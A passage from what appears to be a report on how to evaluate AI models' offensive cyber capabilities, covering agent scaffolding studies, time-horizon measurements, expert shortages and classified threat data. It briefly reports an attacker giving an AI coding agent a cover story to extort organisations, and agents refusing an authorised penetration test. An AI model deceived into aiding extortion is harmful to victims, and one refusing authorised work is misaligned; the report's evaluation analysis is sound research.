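They nevertheless took the unchanged CTF score as a sign that the model was no better at real attacks than its predecessor. This is reasonable as a test of the product Amazon was selling, but it doesn't show what an attacker could do after getting round the filters. An evaluator used to testing models would have wanted to distinguish inability from refusal before drawing a conclusion.

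The most useful evidence on tools comes from a comparison of working professionals with AI agents, which are language models plus the software that lets them use tools and keep working. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2026), Lin, Jones and colleagues recruited ten professionals to look for weaknesses in a large university's computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 machines. Penetration testing means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its flaws. Each participant received $2,000 and the same starting computer, and agreed to work for at least ten hours. The researchers gave the same job to six existing agents and to two versions of ARTEMIS, an agent they had built. The researchers scored every valid finding for its technical difficulty and its seriousness to the university.

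The best human scored 111.4. One version of ARTEMIS came second with 95.2, ahead of the other nine people. Of the 11 flaws it reported, 9 were real. The other version scored 53.2. The existing agents did much worse. Three found nothing, because two refused the task and one stalled while exploring the network.

Some of these agents ran on the same model, GPT-5, which makes it possible to see how much the surrounding software mattered:

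| Agent running on GPT-5 | Score on the university network | Cybench puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 53.2 | 48.6% |
| Codex | 38.6 | Not reported |
| CyAgent | 19.4 | 45.9% |

ARTEMIS and CyAgent scored so closely on the puzzles that Lin and colleagues attributed the difference to chance. On a real network, ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as high as CyAgent. They think this is because ARTEMIS helps the model plan, take notes and keep working for a long time, but adds no knowledge of security. CyAgent stopped after just under two hours and Codex after less than 20 minutes, while ARTEMIS was still running after ten hours.

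Simple tools are therefore enough for an evaluator who only runs puzzles. Running a range or testing a live network requires more complex tools, and the skills involved look more like software engineering for language models than like hacking. Someone has to work out how to summarise a long run so that the model still has the information it needs, when to start a second copy of the model on a side task, and how to filter out false alarms.

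This experiment is limited because it used a single, mostly Unix network and a scoring scheme that rewarded difficult attacks more than ordinary penetration testing would. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. ARTEMIS also raised more false alarms than the people did, and the agents had trouble with anything that needed a graphical interface.

The professionals' scores ranged from 25.4 to 111.4, so the same model could look brilliant or mediocre depending on which person served as the baseline. Two flaws appeared in most participants' reports, but most of the others appeared in only one or two. This variation in findings gives some support to the memo's idea of paying several groups to build tests.

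### When the tools improve by themselves

For now, funders should probably look for security companies with a strong AI engineering team, but some of the difficulty of elicitation is disappearing. The simplest form of elicitation is to let the model run for longer. AISI's paper found that raising the budget on its ranges from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, and that this required no particular technical skill from the person running the model.

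RAND, an American research organisation, first ran a study in which novices and more technical people, some with a background in security, had eight hours to attempt CTFs with help from the leading chatbots of August 2025. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants generally struggled, that the chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and that almost nobody solved the harder puzzles.

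The researchers then gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, Anthropic's ready-made programming agent, running on two models available in April 2026. It solved each puzzle in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the person supervising had little to do except deal with frozen programs.

A security professional who read only the first result could have concluded that AI gave attackers little help. That was a reasonable conclusion about chatbots in August 2025, but within eight months it was no longer accurate for the AI products on sale, even though the puzzles and people's knowledge of hacking hadn't changed.

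Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these puzzles. This goes slightly beyond what they tested, since they operated the agent themselves and didn't recruit a new group of beginners. The inference still seems sound, given how little the operator contributed. The reason for the change is harder to identify, because the models were newer and also had tools that the chatbots lacked. The researchers also noticed one model using progress that another had left behind on a target. They present this as a warning about half-repaired systems, but it is also a problem for evaluators, who have to reset everything between runs to avoid crediting one model with another's work.

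Claude Code, running on an older model, was one of the agents that refused to take part in the university experiment. An evaluator can't assume that a ready-made agent will cooperate, or that it will get the best from a model if it does. AISI had a similar difficulty when open-weight models stalled on its ranges, because it couldn't tell from the record whether a model lacked the security skill for that step or had lost track of a long task. To find out, a specialist would have to work with the model and give it hints, as AISI already does with its puzzles. If a small hint about security gets the model moving, it lacked the knowledge, but the tools may be at fault if it only needed a reminder of what it had already found.

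That kind of work needs expertise in both security and elicitation. Learning to break into networks well can take ten years, whereas a good engineer can probably learn to run agents well in months, partly because companies keep improving the ready-made ones. Security experts who learn elicitation, or who work beside people who know it, therefore seem better placed to do this work than AI researchers who try to learn security. Naptime and Zero Energy both fit this pattern.

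### Whether a high score means a real threat

Even with perfect elicitation, a range only shows that a model can do something. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), both of the technology company Cisco, argue that evaluators have too often treated this capability as risk. They start from the standard way of assessing a risk, which is to identify a hazard, then estimate how often it will occur and how much harm it will do. A benchmark identifies a hazard. It also helps partly with estimating frequency, since attackers won't use a tool that doesn't work, but it provides almost no information about harm.

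Attackers are also more likely to adopt a tool that cuts their costs, lets them attack many more victims, is easy to use or helps them avoid detection. The harm then depends on who the attackers are, whether the method is new to defenders and how many more people can now attempt it.

Phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, is the main example. The FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had appeared in late 2022 and researchers had shown that language models write convincing phishing emails. An industry group that tracks phishing saw a sudden fall that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. If so, the difficulty of writing the emails was probably never what limited phishing.

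Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite an argument by the researcher Cormac Herley that some scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how persuasively a model writes would measure the wrong thing, even if it were expertly designed.

AISI drew nearly the opposite conclusion at about the same time. Ghanem said its cyber team had cut back on studies of phishing and fraud because the evidence for those risks was already good enough. The two views are compatible if AISI meant that models can do the work, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda meant that criminals weren't yet gaining much from it. If an evaluation reported only a score, readers would have to guess which claim it supported.

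Some of their case is out of date. They tested models as assistants that answer an attacker's questions, and judged the risk moderate because the advantage was limited. None of their hundred questions covered moving from one machine to another inside a network, which is much of what AISI's ranges test, and a chatbot that answers questions is a very different tool from an agent that takes over a network. Attackers also seem to be adopting AI. In December 2026 The Jakarta Post reported recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, though it didn't say how much the AI contributed. But they are still right that a model could score 100% on a range and change little if criminals already had a cheaper way to do the same thing.

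Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend that academics work more closely with industry, and that evaluators model attackers more realistically and measure costs. Bringing in more of the right practitioners would help with some of this. A penetration tester can point out that a plan is too noisy to work against a monitored network, or that a skilled person would do the job faster. Lin and colleagues made a start on costs by calculating that some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional.

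But penetration testers have permission to break in, while criminals have to hide, collect the money and avoid arrest. A professional's hourly rate is a poor guide to the cost of that extra work. Threat intelligence analysts, investigators and incident responders are the people who know about it. Some of their material is public, such as a leaked manual from the Conti ransomware group that describes the software its members installed and the commands they ran. An evaluator could use the manual to check whether a test resembles what criminals do.

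These specialists can also compare simulated targets with real ones. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the simulated target Zero Energy may be more secure than many working company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also said the test gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

Threat intelligence describes what attackers did with the tools they had, which may not show what they will do with newer ones. An analyst in 2023 could have correctly reported that language models had made little difference to phishing, but would have had no special insight into what agents would do three years later. A grant to a company like SpecterOps should buy a good cyber range and a competent attack on it, but to find out whether anyone would use the model that way, the funder would have to involve people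 who watch real attackers, and ask them again each time the models change.

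## How many qualified people there are, in and out of government

Millions of people work in cybersecurity, but most of them do jobs such as monitoring networks, managing risk and checking that their employers follow the rules. Far fewer can build a hacking task that challenges a current AI model, and fewer still also know how to test models. Official statistics and industry surveys count only the whole workforce, so the best evidence on these smaller groups is how many people evaluators have managed to recruit and where they have had too few.

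### What the workforce figures count

The best-known global figures come from ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals. Its *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024) put the active workforce at 5.5 million and the "workforce gap" at 4.8 million. ISC2 estimated the gap by asking people in the field how many staff their organisations needed to be properly secure, and comparing the answer with the number already working. If a hospital's security manager thinks she needs ten staff but has money for six, this method adds four people to the gap, even though the hospital has no vacancies and may never create any.

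ISC2 dropped the estimate a year later. Its *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) reports an online survey of 16,029 people, conducted in July and August 2025, who said that missing skills mattered more than missing staff. In the survey, 34% thought they had the right number of people, but 59% reported critical or significant skills needs. Asked for the causes, 30% said they couldn't find people with the right skills and 29% said they couldn't afford to hire enough people. The old gap estimate therefore partly measured tight budgets. The job titles ISC2 lists for respondents include IT managers, auditors and project managers, but not penetration testers.

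The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* estimates that about 143,000 people work in cybersecurity. It starts from the previous year's total, adds people who entered through degrees, apprenticeships and retraining, and subtracts those who left. The report uses "gap" differently, to mean the net shortfall of new entrants over a year, which it puts at 3,800 people. The gap was 11,100 in the 2023 edition, and it fell partly because employers wanted fewer people. Neither national nor global gaps measure how many experts an evaluator could hire.

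More relevantly, 30% of British businesses lacked advanced skills such as penetration testing and interpreting malicious code. But this figure still counts employers rather than qualified people, and most employers need someone to test their own systems, which is easier than devising tests that challenge the newest models. Most specialist firms are also small. The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* counts 2,603 companies selling security products or services, with the equivalent of 69,600 full-time staff between them, but the earlier survey found that the median company had only three or four people in cyber roles. Few companies that size could spare a team for months to build a cyber range.

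The main count of the US government's cyber workforce comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. For *Cyber Workforce* (2025), GAO asked the head offices of 23 civilian agencies for the figures they already had. The offices reported at least 63,934 federal employees and 4,151 contractors as of April 2024. These totals include general IT staff, because the official definition covers IT as well as security.

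GAO calls the data incomplete and unreliable, and the reported spending per contractor shows why. The agencies reported spending at least $5.2 billion a year on those contractors, or about $1.25 million each, compared with about $145,000 for each federal employee. The agencies probably knew more about what they had spent on contracts than about how many people worked on them, and 22 of the 23 had partial data or none on their contractors. They are unlikely to know how many of those contractors could write an exploit.

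Recent job advertisements suggest the security job market has weakened. Help Net Security's *The cyber talent shortage?* (2026) reports that US employers posted 235,786 security jobs from January to September 2026, the fewest for those months in four years of data from the staffing firm CyberSN. Advertisements for penetration testers fell by nearly half from 2025. By contrast, Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (2026) reports that advertisements for security research roles rose 26.1%.

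Weaker demand for penetration testers could make it easier for evaluators to hire them. But job advertisements don't show how many people employers hired or how skilled the available candidates are, and 2025 was an unusually busy year. The best vulnerability researchers may still have as many job offers as ever.

### Government testers and the agencies behind them

GAO's count doesn't show how many people in the US government could work on AI evaluations. It excludes the Defense Department and intelligence staff, and therefore the National Security Agency (NSA). It includes the departments that contain CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. But GAO published only combined totals, because agencies consider their individual figures sensitive.

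The count also predates large cuts. CISA began 2025 with about 3,400 staff and lost roughly a third of them during the year. The NSA, whose size is secret, reportedly planned to cut up to 2,000 civilian employees in 2025. The civilian testing bodies are much smaller. AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, but they covered all the risks it studies, not just cyber. CAISI has had less money. Congress allowed its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million for 2024.

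The United States has tried to make up for this by borrowing specialists from other agencies. In November 2024 CAISI's predecessor set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, whose founding members included the NSA, CISA, and the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories. The taskforce gives a small testing body access to specialists it could never afford to employ. But an analyst who spends a month on an AI test is away from their usual job, and agencies that are losing staff can spare less time.

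Section 2(f) of Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the government's personnel office 60 days to expand the routes by which the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme for technologists, hires and places cybersecurity specialists. It does not specify a number of posts or any new money.

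The hiring instruction is also in the part of the order about upgrading government systems, so many recruits will probably defend networks instead of testing models. The order's classified benchmark had the same 60-day deadline, so existing staff and contractors must have done most of any work finished by then.

Hiring is difficult even when an agency has permission. GAO reported in January 2025 that the departments it studied, including the parents of CAISI and CISA, named inadequate funding and trouble recruiting and retaining cyber staff as major problems, and that none had checked whether its remedies worked. The UK government's survey found that 58% of public sector organisations outsourced some of their security. This fits the memo's description of expertise spread across government and industry, but it also means that an agency and a third-party evaluator may compete for the same contractors.

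### The Lyptus study

Lyptus Research, a small Australian non-profit, has made one of the most detailed public attempts to measure models against security professionals. It grew out of a project by its founder, Sean Peters, who received grants to move into AI safety research.

Both projects used a method from METR, the evaluation non-profit. Researchers find out how long each task takes a skilled person, then give the same tasks to a model and fit a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The length at which the model succeeds half the time is its "50% time horizon". A model that solved nearly every ten-minute task, half of the three-hour tasks and very few day-long ones would have a horizon of three hours. Repeating this for models released over several years gives a trend.

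For the first version, *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) combined five sets of tasks. They ranged from 200 terminal commands that Peters wrote himself, each taking a person one to 30 seconds, to CTFs lasting several hours. He estimated that the best models had a horizon of about six minutes, and that this horizon was doubling roughly every five months.

The human times were a serious weakness. For one set of puzzles, Peters used the time of the first team to solve each one in a competition, and he then used those times to estimate others. If a typical expert needs three hours for a puzzle but the fastest team solved it in 30 minutes, a model that solves it gets credit for only half an hour's work. Peters later agreed with a reader that this could help explain why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's for software engineering. *Extending cyber task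 horizons* (2025) also lists as a limitation that each model had only one attempt at a task.

Lyptus Research recruited professionals for its study. Its recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered short-term paid work on tasks matched to people's skills, such as exploiting compiled programs. Ten practitioners took part. According to 4o4-ai's *import ai 452 scaling laws for cyberwar*, a summary of a newsletter about the study, the tasks came from seven benchmarks and the professionals helped calibrate the time estimates.

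The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the main results, from 291 tasks:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Doubling time since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| Best models' 50% horizon, with 2 million tokens per task | About 3 hours |
| GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon, with 10 million tokens | 10.5 hours |
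| Open models' lag behind closed ones | 5.7 months |

Most of the jump from six minutes to three hours probably reflects changes in method. The two sets of leading models are about eight months apart, and at either study's recent doubling rate, a six-minute horizon would have grown to less than 20 minutes in that time. Better estimates of human times, different tasks and more generous conditions for the models presumably account for much of the rest. Estimates of how fast models improve may therefore be more reliable than claims that a model can do a particular number of hours of expert work.

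Ten participants were also few for 291 tasks. Having three people attempt each task would have required 873 attempts, or about 87 per participant. Calibrating estimates was a sensible compromise, but it made the human side of the comparison depend partly on judgement. The tasks were also separate technical problems, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model could remain hidden on a monitored network.

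With the larger computing budget, the time horizon is 10.5 hours, which is longer than a working day. Data on how long people take to complete tasks of that length are especially scarce. A government institute has had the same problem.

### The shortage of long tasks

AISI also tracks time horizons, but uses an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Two newer models then exceeded both trends. The long end of the scale still depends on AISI's six longest tasks, of eight to 12 hours, and on the few human completion times it has for them.

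AISI checked whether its February estimate depended on any single model. When it removed models one at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that the choice of models had little effect, but there were only six long tasks, and those could easily happen to suit the models' strengths. AISI acknowledges that a larger sample might raise or lower its estimates.

AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because models otherwise succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. The cap lets AISI compare models under the same conditions, but attackers have no reason to stay within it. To measure what models can do with more computing, AISI needs harder tasks and people who can attempt them.

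Each improvement in models therefore increases the demand for expert time, because longer tasks take more hours to write, check and attempt, and fewer people can finish them. A competent student might provide a useful completion time for a one-hour website puzzle, but a two-day task that involves taking apart unfamiliar firmware might need someone with years of experience in that exact specialism.

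Evaluators also need more than one person to attempt each task. The ten professionals Lin and colleagues tested on a university network found 49 different flaws between them, but each person found only 3 to 13. The time they spent actively typing didn't correlate with their success. If only one person attempts a task and happens to notice the right clue early, the evaluator will conclude that the task is short.

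### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an evaluator wants human times for 50 tasks of eight hours each, with three people attempting every task. This is an illustration, not an estimate of any real programme:

50 tasks × 8 hours × 3 people = 1,200 expert hours

If each expert could spare one 40-hour week, the evaluator would need 30 experts, three times as many as Lyptus recruited. Those 1,200 hours are enough only if every attempt succeeds. If a third of attempts fail after the full eight hours, getting three successful times for each task would take 1,800 hours on average. The hours needed also grow in proportion to task length.

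| Length of each task | Hours if every attempt succeeds | Hours if a third of attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| 16 hours | 2,400 | 3,600 |
| 40 hours | 6,000 | 9,000 |

If horizons continue to double about every five months, models will go from eight-hour tasks to 40-hour ones in roughly a year. The evaluator would then need 150 people for a week each, even if none of them failed. That doesn't include the time needed to write the tasks, check for shortcuts and fix whatever breaks.

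Finding 30 suitable people who are all free at the right time is much harder than paying them, especially if several evaluators want them at once. At $60 an hour, the rate Lin and colleagues used for a professional, 1,200 hours would cost $72,000. At $200 an hour, the most their own participants could earn, the same hours would cost $240,000. Top specialists might charge more, but these are modest sums for a government.

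### People who can also test models

Nobody seems to have a good count of people skilled in both offensive security and testing AI models. Help Net Security reports that advertisements for "AI security engineers" more than tripled in 2026, to about 2,400, but CyberSN classes these as defensive jobs. In ISC2's survey, AI was the most common skills need, at 41%. The AI skill respondents most often wanted was using it to detect and respond to threats, which doesn't require knowing how to get the best attack out of a model.

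Employers are still working out what jobs combining AI and security involve. In Infosecurity Magazine's *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (2026), ISC2's chief executive, Scott Beale, describes hiring needs in this area as uncertain and says that a bank and a hospital would describe the same job very differently. A funder therefore can't simply look for a recognised qualification.

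Research teams have therefore relied on small numbers of specialists. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) used four security experts to develop nine risk scenarios and nine experts to estimate how much AI would help attackers. A single expert reviewed all of these estimates. One such project may be able to find enough people, but ten might ask many of the same ones.

The shortage of people who know both hacking and AI agents is easier to work around than the shortage of people who can build hard tasks. A penetration tester can work with an engineer who runs AI agents, but two average hackers usually can't replace one person who knows how to exploit an unfamiliar industrial controller.

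### Making scarce experts go further

Competitions can reach far more people than a study like Lyptus's. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and training, reports on a four-day contest in November 2025 with 36 challenges. In it, 958 human teams made at least one attempt, alongside 120 teams of AI agents. An evaluator could use such contests to measure short and medium-length tasks cheaply and to find talented people to hire.

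Cybersecurity contest results measure teams, often count only the fastest ones, and include only people who chose to enter. When a contestant abandons a hard puzzle to collect easier points, the result gives little information about how long the puzzle would have taken. Organisers would also have to ensure that the human group didn't use AI. Competitions are least useful for the 40-hour tasks where evaluators most need help, because few people will do a week of difficult work for the chance of a prize.

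Hiring specialist contractors is better for those tasks, because the evaluator can choose the people, keep the material private and pay them to continue. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes private challenges that involve decoding custom network protocols and linking several vulnerabilities into a working attack. Models have started to solve some challenges that they previously could not, so even a specialist company has to keep replacing its hardest ones. *Commercial offensive cyber capabilities*, from the UK's science department (DSIT), found that companies simulating attacks for clients still relied on specialised manual work, so a contractor may not be able to expand quickly even if a government offers more money.

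AI can do some of the work of writing evaluation tasks. A model could fill a simulated company with plausible emails, produce variations on an existing puzzle or write the code around a flaw that an expert has chosen. Hiding a weakness is often easier than finding it, so a model might even help build a task that it couldn't solve. Experts would still have to check that the intended solution works, that there are no easier ones and that the task resembles something an attacker would do. Models could also estimate how long a person would need to complete a task, but somebody has to compare a sample of those estimates with the times people actually take.

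Not every test needs a measurement of how long a human expert would take. If a model takes over a well-defended network, the result matters whether an expert would have needed 20 hours or 60. These times are more useful for tracking trends and comparing tasks. Evaluators could therefore reserve their best experts for designing and checking a few very hard tests, time several experts on a sample of the long tasks, and use calibrated estimates for the rest.

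## How much of the needed information is classified

An evaluator with the right staff still needs facts about attackers and their targets, such as which flaws attackers use, how they move through a network and how much harm they could do. Thurnherr and colleagues assume that a large proportion of this information isn't classified. They are very likely right, but test builders still can't get a lot of the unclassified information. The classified information ranges from barely relevant to very important, depending on the test.

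### Four kinds of information

Classified information is information that a government has formally restricted to people with both a security clearance and a need to know. For example, a penetration tester who still holds a Top Secret clearance from an old defence job couldn't read the NSA's files on Russian hackers just because she was writing a test about them. An agency would have to agree that her project needs the files, and she would have to read them in an approved room and keep her notes on approved computers.

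People withhold sensitive unclassified information for commercial, legal or safety reasons. Examples include a power company's network diagrams, evidence in a criminal case, and details of an unfixed software flaw.

Some of this information, such as a security company's records of break-ins at its clients, is proprietary, meaning that a company owns it and decides who may see it. A test builder can sometimes buy it or persuade the owner to share it, which is rarely possible with police evidence.

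Public information is open to anyone, including attackers and the companies that train AI models.

An unclassified government document can still carry restrictions. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) is marked "UNCLASSIFIED" on every page, but it also includes a warning near the front against sharing it without permission, because some of its contents are confidential, sensitive or protected by law. The report is nevertheless available online.

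Information that is not classified may still be unavailable. The owner may refuse to share it, a contract with a client may forbid sharing, or the records may contain personal data. The Frontier Model Forum notes that even companies that want to exchange information about misuse have to work around legal limits, privacy and commercial interests. In one respect, a third party may find proprietary information harder to get than classified information, because governments have a procedure for granting clearances, whereas a security company has no duty to consider a request for its case files.

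### What a test builder needs to know

Information about known software flaws is almost entirely public. The CVE list gives each disclosed flaw an identifier, and NIST runs a database with further details. CISA publishes a catalogue of flaws that attackers have actually used. Free hacking tools include working attacks for many older flaws. Third-party evaluators have as much of this material as governments do. But AI models have probably trained on it too, so evaluation builders may have to disguise a known flaw or put it in unfamiliar software.

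Attackers' methods are public in outline. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue covers many of them, and Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, publishes M-Trends, an annual summary of its investigations. AI companies also publish reports about attackers who use their models. Jackson and colleagues describe a case from early 2025 in which a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. Anthropic published an account of the case, including how the attacker gave the agent a cover story.

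The details of an attack usually stay with the company that investigated it. A public summary might explain that the attackers stole a password and then moved to a second computer, without mentioning that they failed four times first and spent two days on the wrong server. The case file might record those setbacks, which would make it much more useful to a test builder looking for the step where attackers most need help.

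An undisclosed flaw, often called a zero-day, is classified if an intelligence agency is keeping it for its own use, proprietary if a security company plans to sell it, and sensitive if a researcher has reported it to the software's maker but the maker has not yet fixed it. But test builders rarely need anyone else's zero-days, because they can plant a new flaw in a program or ask the model to look for unknown flaws in current software, as Irregular did with GPT-6 Astra.

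Many layouts of real industrial systems are sensitive but not classified. They mostly belong to the companies that run the systems, and equipment makers and regulators hold some of the details. Equipment manuals and technical standards are easier to find, and a control-systems engineer can use them to design a plausible factory or substation. The engineer would still not know which equipment a particular utility uses, how the utility has configured it, or which safety systems would stop an attack. This missing information matters if the test is about one real target, but much less if it measures general skill with industrial equipment.

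Governments classify most of what they know about other states' intentions and best abilities. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sharing Classified Cyber Threat Information With the Private Sector* (2018), the NSA intercepts foreign communications and breaks into adversaries' computers to learn their intentions and study their tools. No private company has the authority to do this. Companies learn about state attackers by investigating break-ins, but what an attacker did to a client may be a poor guide to what the attacker is planning.

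Information about likely damage is scattered, and some of it may not exist. A security clearance wouldn't solve either problem. Victims know what an attack cost them, insurers know what they paid out, and utilities know which failures would cause blackouts. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company's reported losses may overstate the total damage, because customers may have spent their money elsewhere. The same reports can also miss harm to suppliers.

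### Google's private threat data

The framework by Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind shows how much a single company can know about attackers without using classified information. They started from more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. Their sources included activity on Gemini by known hacking groups from more than 20 countries. Google could see this activity because Gemini is its own product.

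The researchers also used Mandiant's records of real intrusions and a public list of major incidents. They then chose seven kinds of attack that were common, harmful and likely to become easier with AI:

- phishing;
- malware, including ransomware;
- flooding a service with traffic until it fails;
- intercepting communications between two computers;
- two common attacks on websites, SQL injection and cross-site scripting;
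- attacks that use zero-days.

Next, they looked for the bottlenecks in such attacks. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated how many days and how much money a Google security specialist of median skill, working without AI, would need to repeat each stage of 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards. These included Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and the WannaCry ransomware. The researchers converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000, and defined a bottleneck as any stage that accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

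| Stage of the attack | Cases in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 of 13 | 19% |
| Weaponisation (preparing the attack software) | 9 of 13 | 36% |
| Delivery | 4 of 13 | 8% |
| Exploitation | 4 of 13 | 10% |
| Installation | 2 of 13 | 3% |
| Command and control (directing the software remotely) | 3 of 13 | 6% |
| Actions on objectives (stealing data or doing damage) | 5 of 13 | 18% |

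These estimates are rough. For six of the 13 attacks, only one expert made a full estimate and a second commented on it. The average cost of the final stage also fell from $525,000 to $16,500 when the researchers excluded a single attack, the SolarWinds espionage campaign, as an outlier.

Finally, they tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs (now Irregular), and it solved 11. That score is far out of date, but the breakdown by skill is still interesting. The model solved 40% of the challenges about avoiding detection but only about 6% of those about exploiting vulnerabilities, the skill most public tests concentrated on.

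None of the sources that Rodriguez and colleagues list is classified, but a small non-profit could not have repeated the project. One company held the Gemini records and Mandiant's case files and employed the experts, and the challenges came from a supplier that keeps them private.

It is less clear how much the private data improved the test. An introductory security course would cover roughly the same seven kinds of attack. The researchers found their 13 cases in academic work, companies' publications and the press, so an outside group with ten good experts could probably have run a similar survey.

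The records of attempted misuse would be much harder to replace, because they provide direct evidence about whether attackers would bother to use a model, which a test of the model can't provide. For example, they showed that attackers wanted AI to help them research known flaws, add encryption to malware and make fraudulent business emails more persuasive.

Even so, Google's records cover only people who used services Google could observe and whom its analysts recognised as attackers. This gap matters for the most capable attackers, because a careful intelligence agency running an open-weight model on its own computers would not appear in Gemini's records.

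### The ceiling of what states can do

Governments may know more than outside test builders about state cyber agencies, and this is the basis of a serious objection to relying on outsiders. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that evaluators can't rule out misuse by a group of attackers unless they are better than that group at getting dangerous help from the model. To rule out misuse by a state, they would first have to know its maximum capability, which is classified and about which public information supports only limited inferences.

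Suppose a model needs four days to find an unknown flaw in a popular phone and write a working attack. If a hostile state's own specialists would need six months, the model could let the state attack many more people. If the state already has a dozen attacks that work on the same phone, the model adds very little. An outside evaluator would measure four days in both cases and couldn't tell which one applied.

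The public record doesn't make up for the missing classified information, because it contains only attacks that somebody discovered. Investigators have learned a lot about Stuxnet and SolarWinds, but a state's best operation may be one that nobody has noticed. Known attacks therefore show only the minimum a state was capable of at the time.

Government evaluators have an advantage here, although an agency's view of a rival is also an estimate and may be wrong. The agency knows its own country's hackers well and could use their capabilities as a stand-in for those of a rival's hackers. Few third parties could make that comparison.

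Most developers' thresholds, and the tests for them, are mainly about less skilled attackers. For example, Amazon's threshold describes someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking. An evaluator needs no classified information to recruit students who fit that description and measure what they can do without AI, as RAND did with novices.

This reply shows that third parties can build many useful tests without secrets, but it doesn't show that those tests cover the most important risks. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that skilled, well-funded groups may be able to do the greatest harm, even though developers' policies generally don't discuss them. One exception is Microsoft's policy, whose "Critical" level includes a model that enables an expert, well-resourced attacker to use new and effective strategies against hardened targets. To judge whether a strategy is new to such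 an attacker, an evaluator would need some idea of the attacker's existing methods.

Some tests don't need a comparison with attackers. AISI could establish that GPT-6 Astra took over the Zero Energy network without knowing whether Russian or Chinese hackers could do the same. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold also describes what a model can do by itself. A third party could build such tests, although someone with access to intelligence might still have to judge how much the results matter to a state.

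In 2024 there was also some reason to think that states would gain little from AI. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* suggested that skilled attackers might find it easier to do the work themselves than to get a model no better than a person to do it. It added that this could change if models became more capable or could automate attacks on a large scale. Jackson and colleagues describe Anthropic's November 2025 report that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI for 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. At least one such group had apparently decided that AI was worth the effort, so tests that consider only unskilled attackers now miss more of the risk.

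### Nuclear secrets are different

Nuclear weapons are a useful comparison because, under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about their design, manufacture or use is "Restricted Data" as soon as it exists, unless the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government used the law to obtain a temporary ban on a magazine article about how hydrogen bombs work, although its author had used unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so the courts never settled how far the law reaches.

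Most other information in the United States is unclassified unless an authorised official classifies it. Officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A student who finds a flaw in a web browser at home can generally report it to the browser's maker, publish it or sell it.

A private group could legally write very difficult hacking tasks, but it might break the law by writing down the answers to detailed, accurate questions about nuclear weapon design. This difference strongly supports the memo's premise, because companies, universities and hobbyists have produced much of the world's hacking knowledge without needing a government's permission.

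Cyber secrets are also harder to keep once somebody uses them, because an attack leaves traces on the victim's computers, and a defender may recover the software and publish an analysis. Other secrets are leaked, such as EternalBlue, an attack tool that the NSA had reportedly developed. Unknown people leaked it a month before WannaCry used it to spread. Outside test builders can therefore expect to learn about some of today's classified methods eventually, but perhaps years too late to test a new model against them.

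### Over-classification

Governments probably classify more cyber information than they need to. Industry witnesses told a congressional panel that classification often prevented security companies from sharing information with clients, according to Nextgov's *Government Isn't Sharing Cyber Threats As Promised, Private Sector Says* (2017). Former US officials made a similar complaint in CyberScoop's *Why businesses ignore the U.S. government's information sharing programs*. The intelligence agencies' own watchdog also listed over-classification as an obstacle to sharing threat information, according to CyberScoop's *Age-old problems to sharing cyber threat info remain, IG report finds*.

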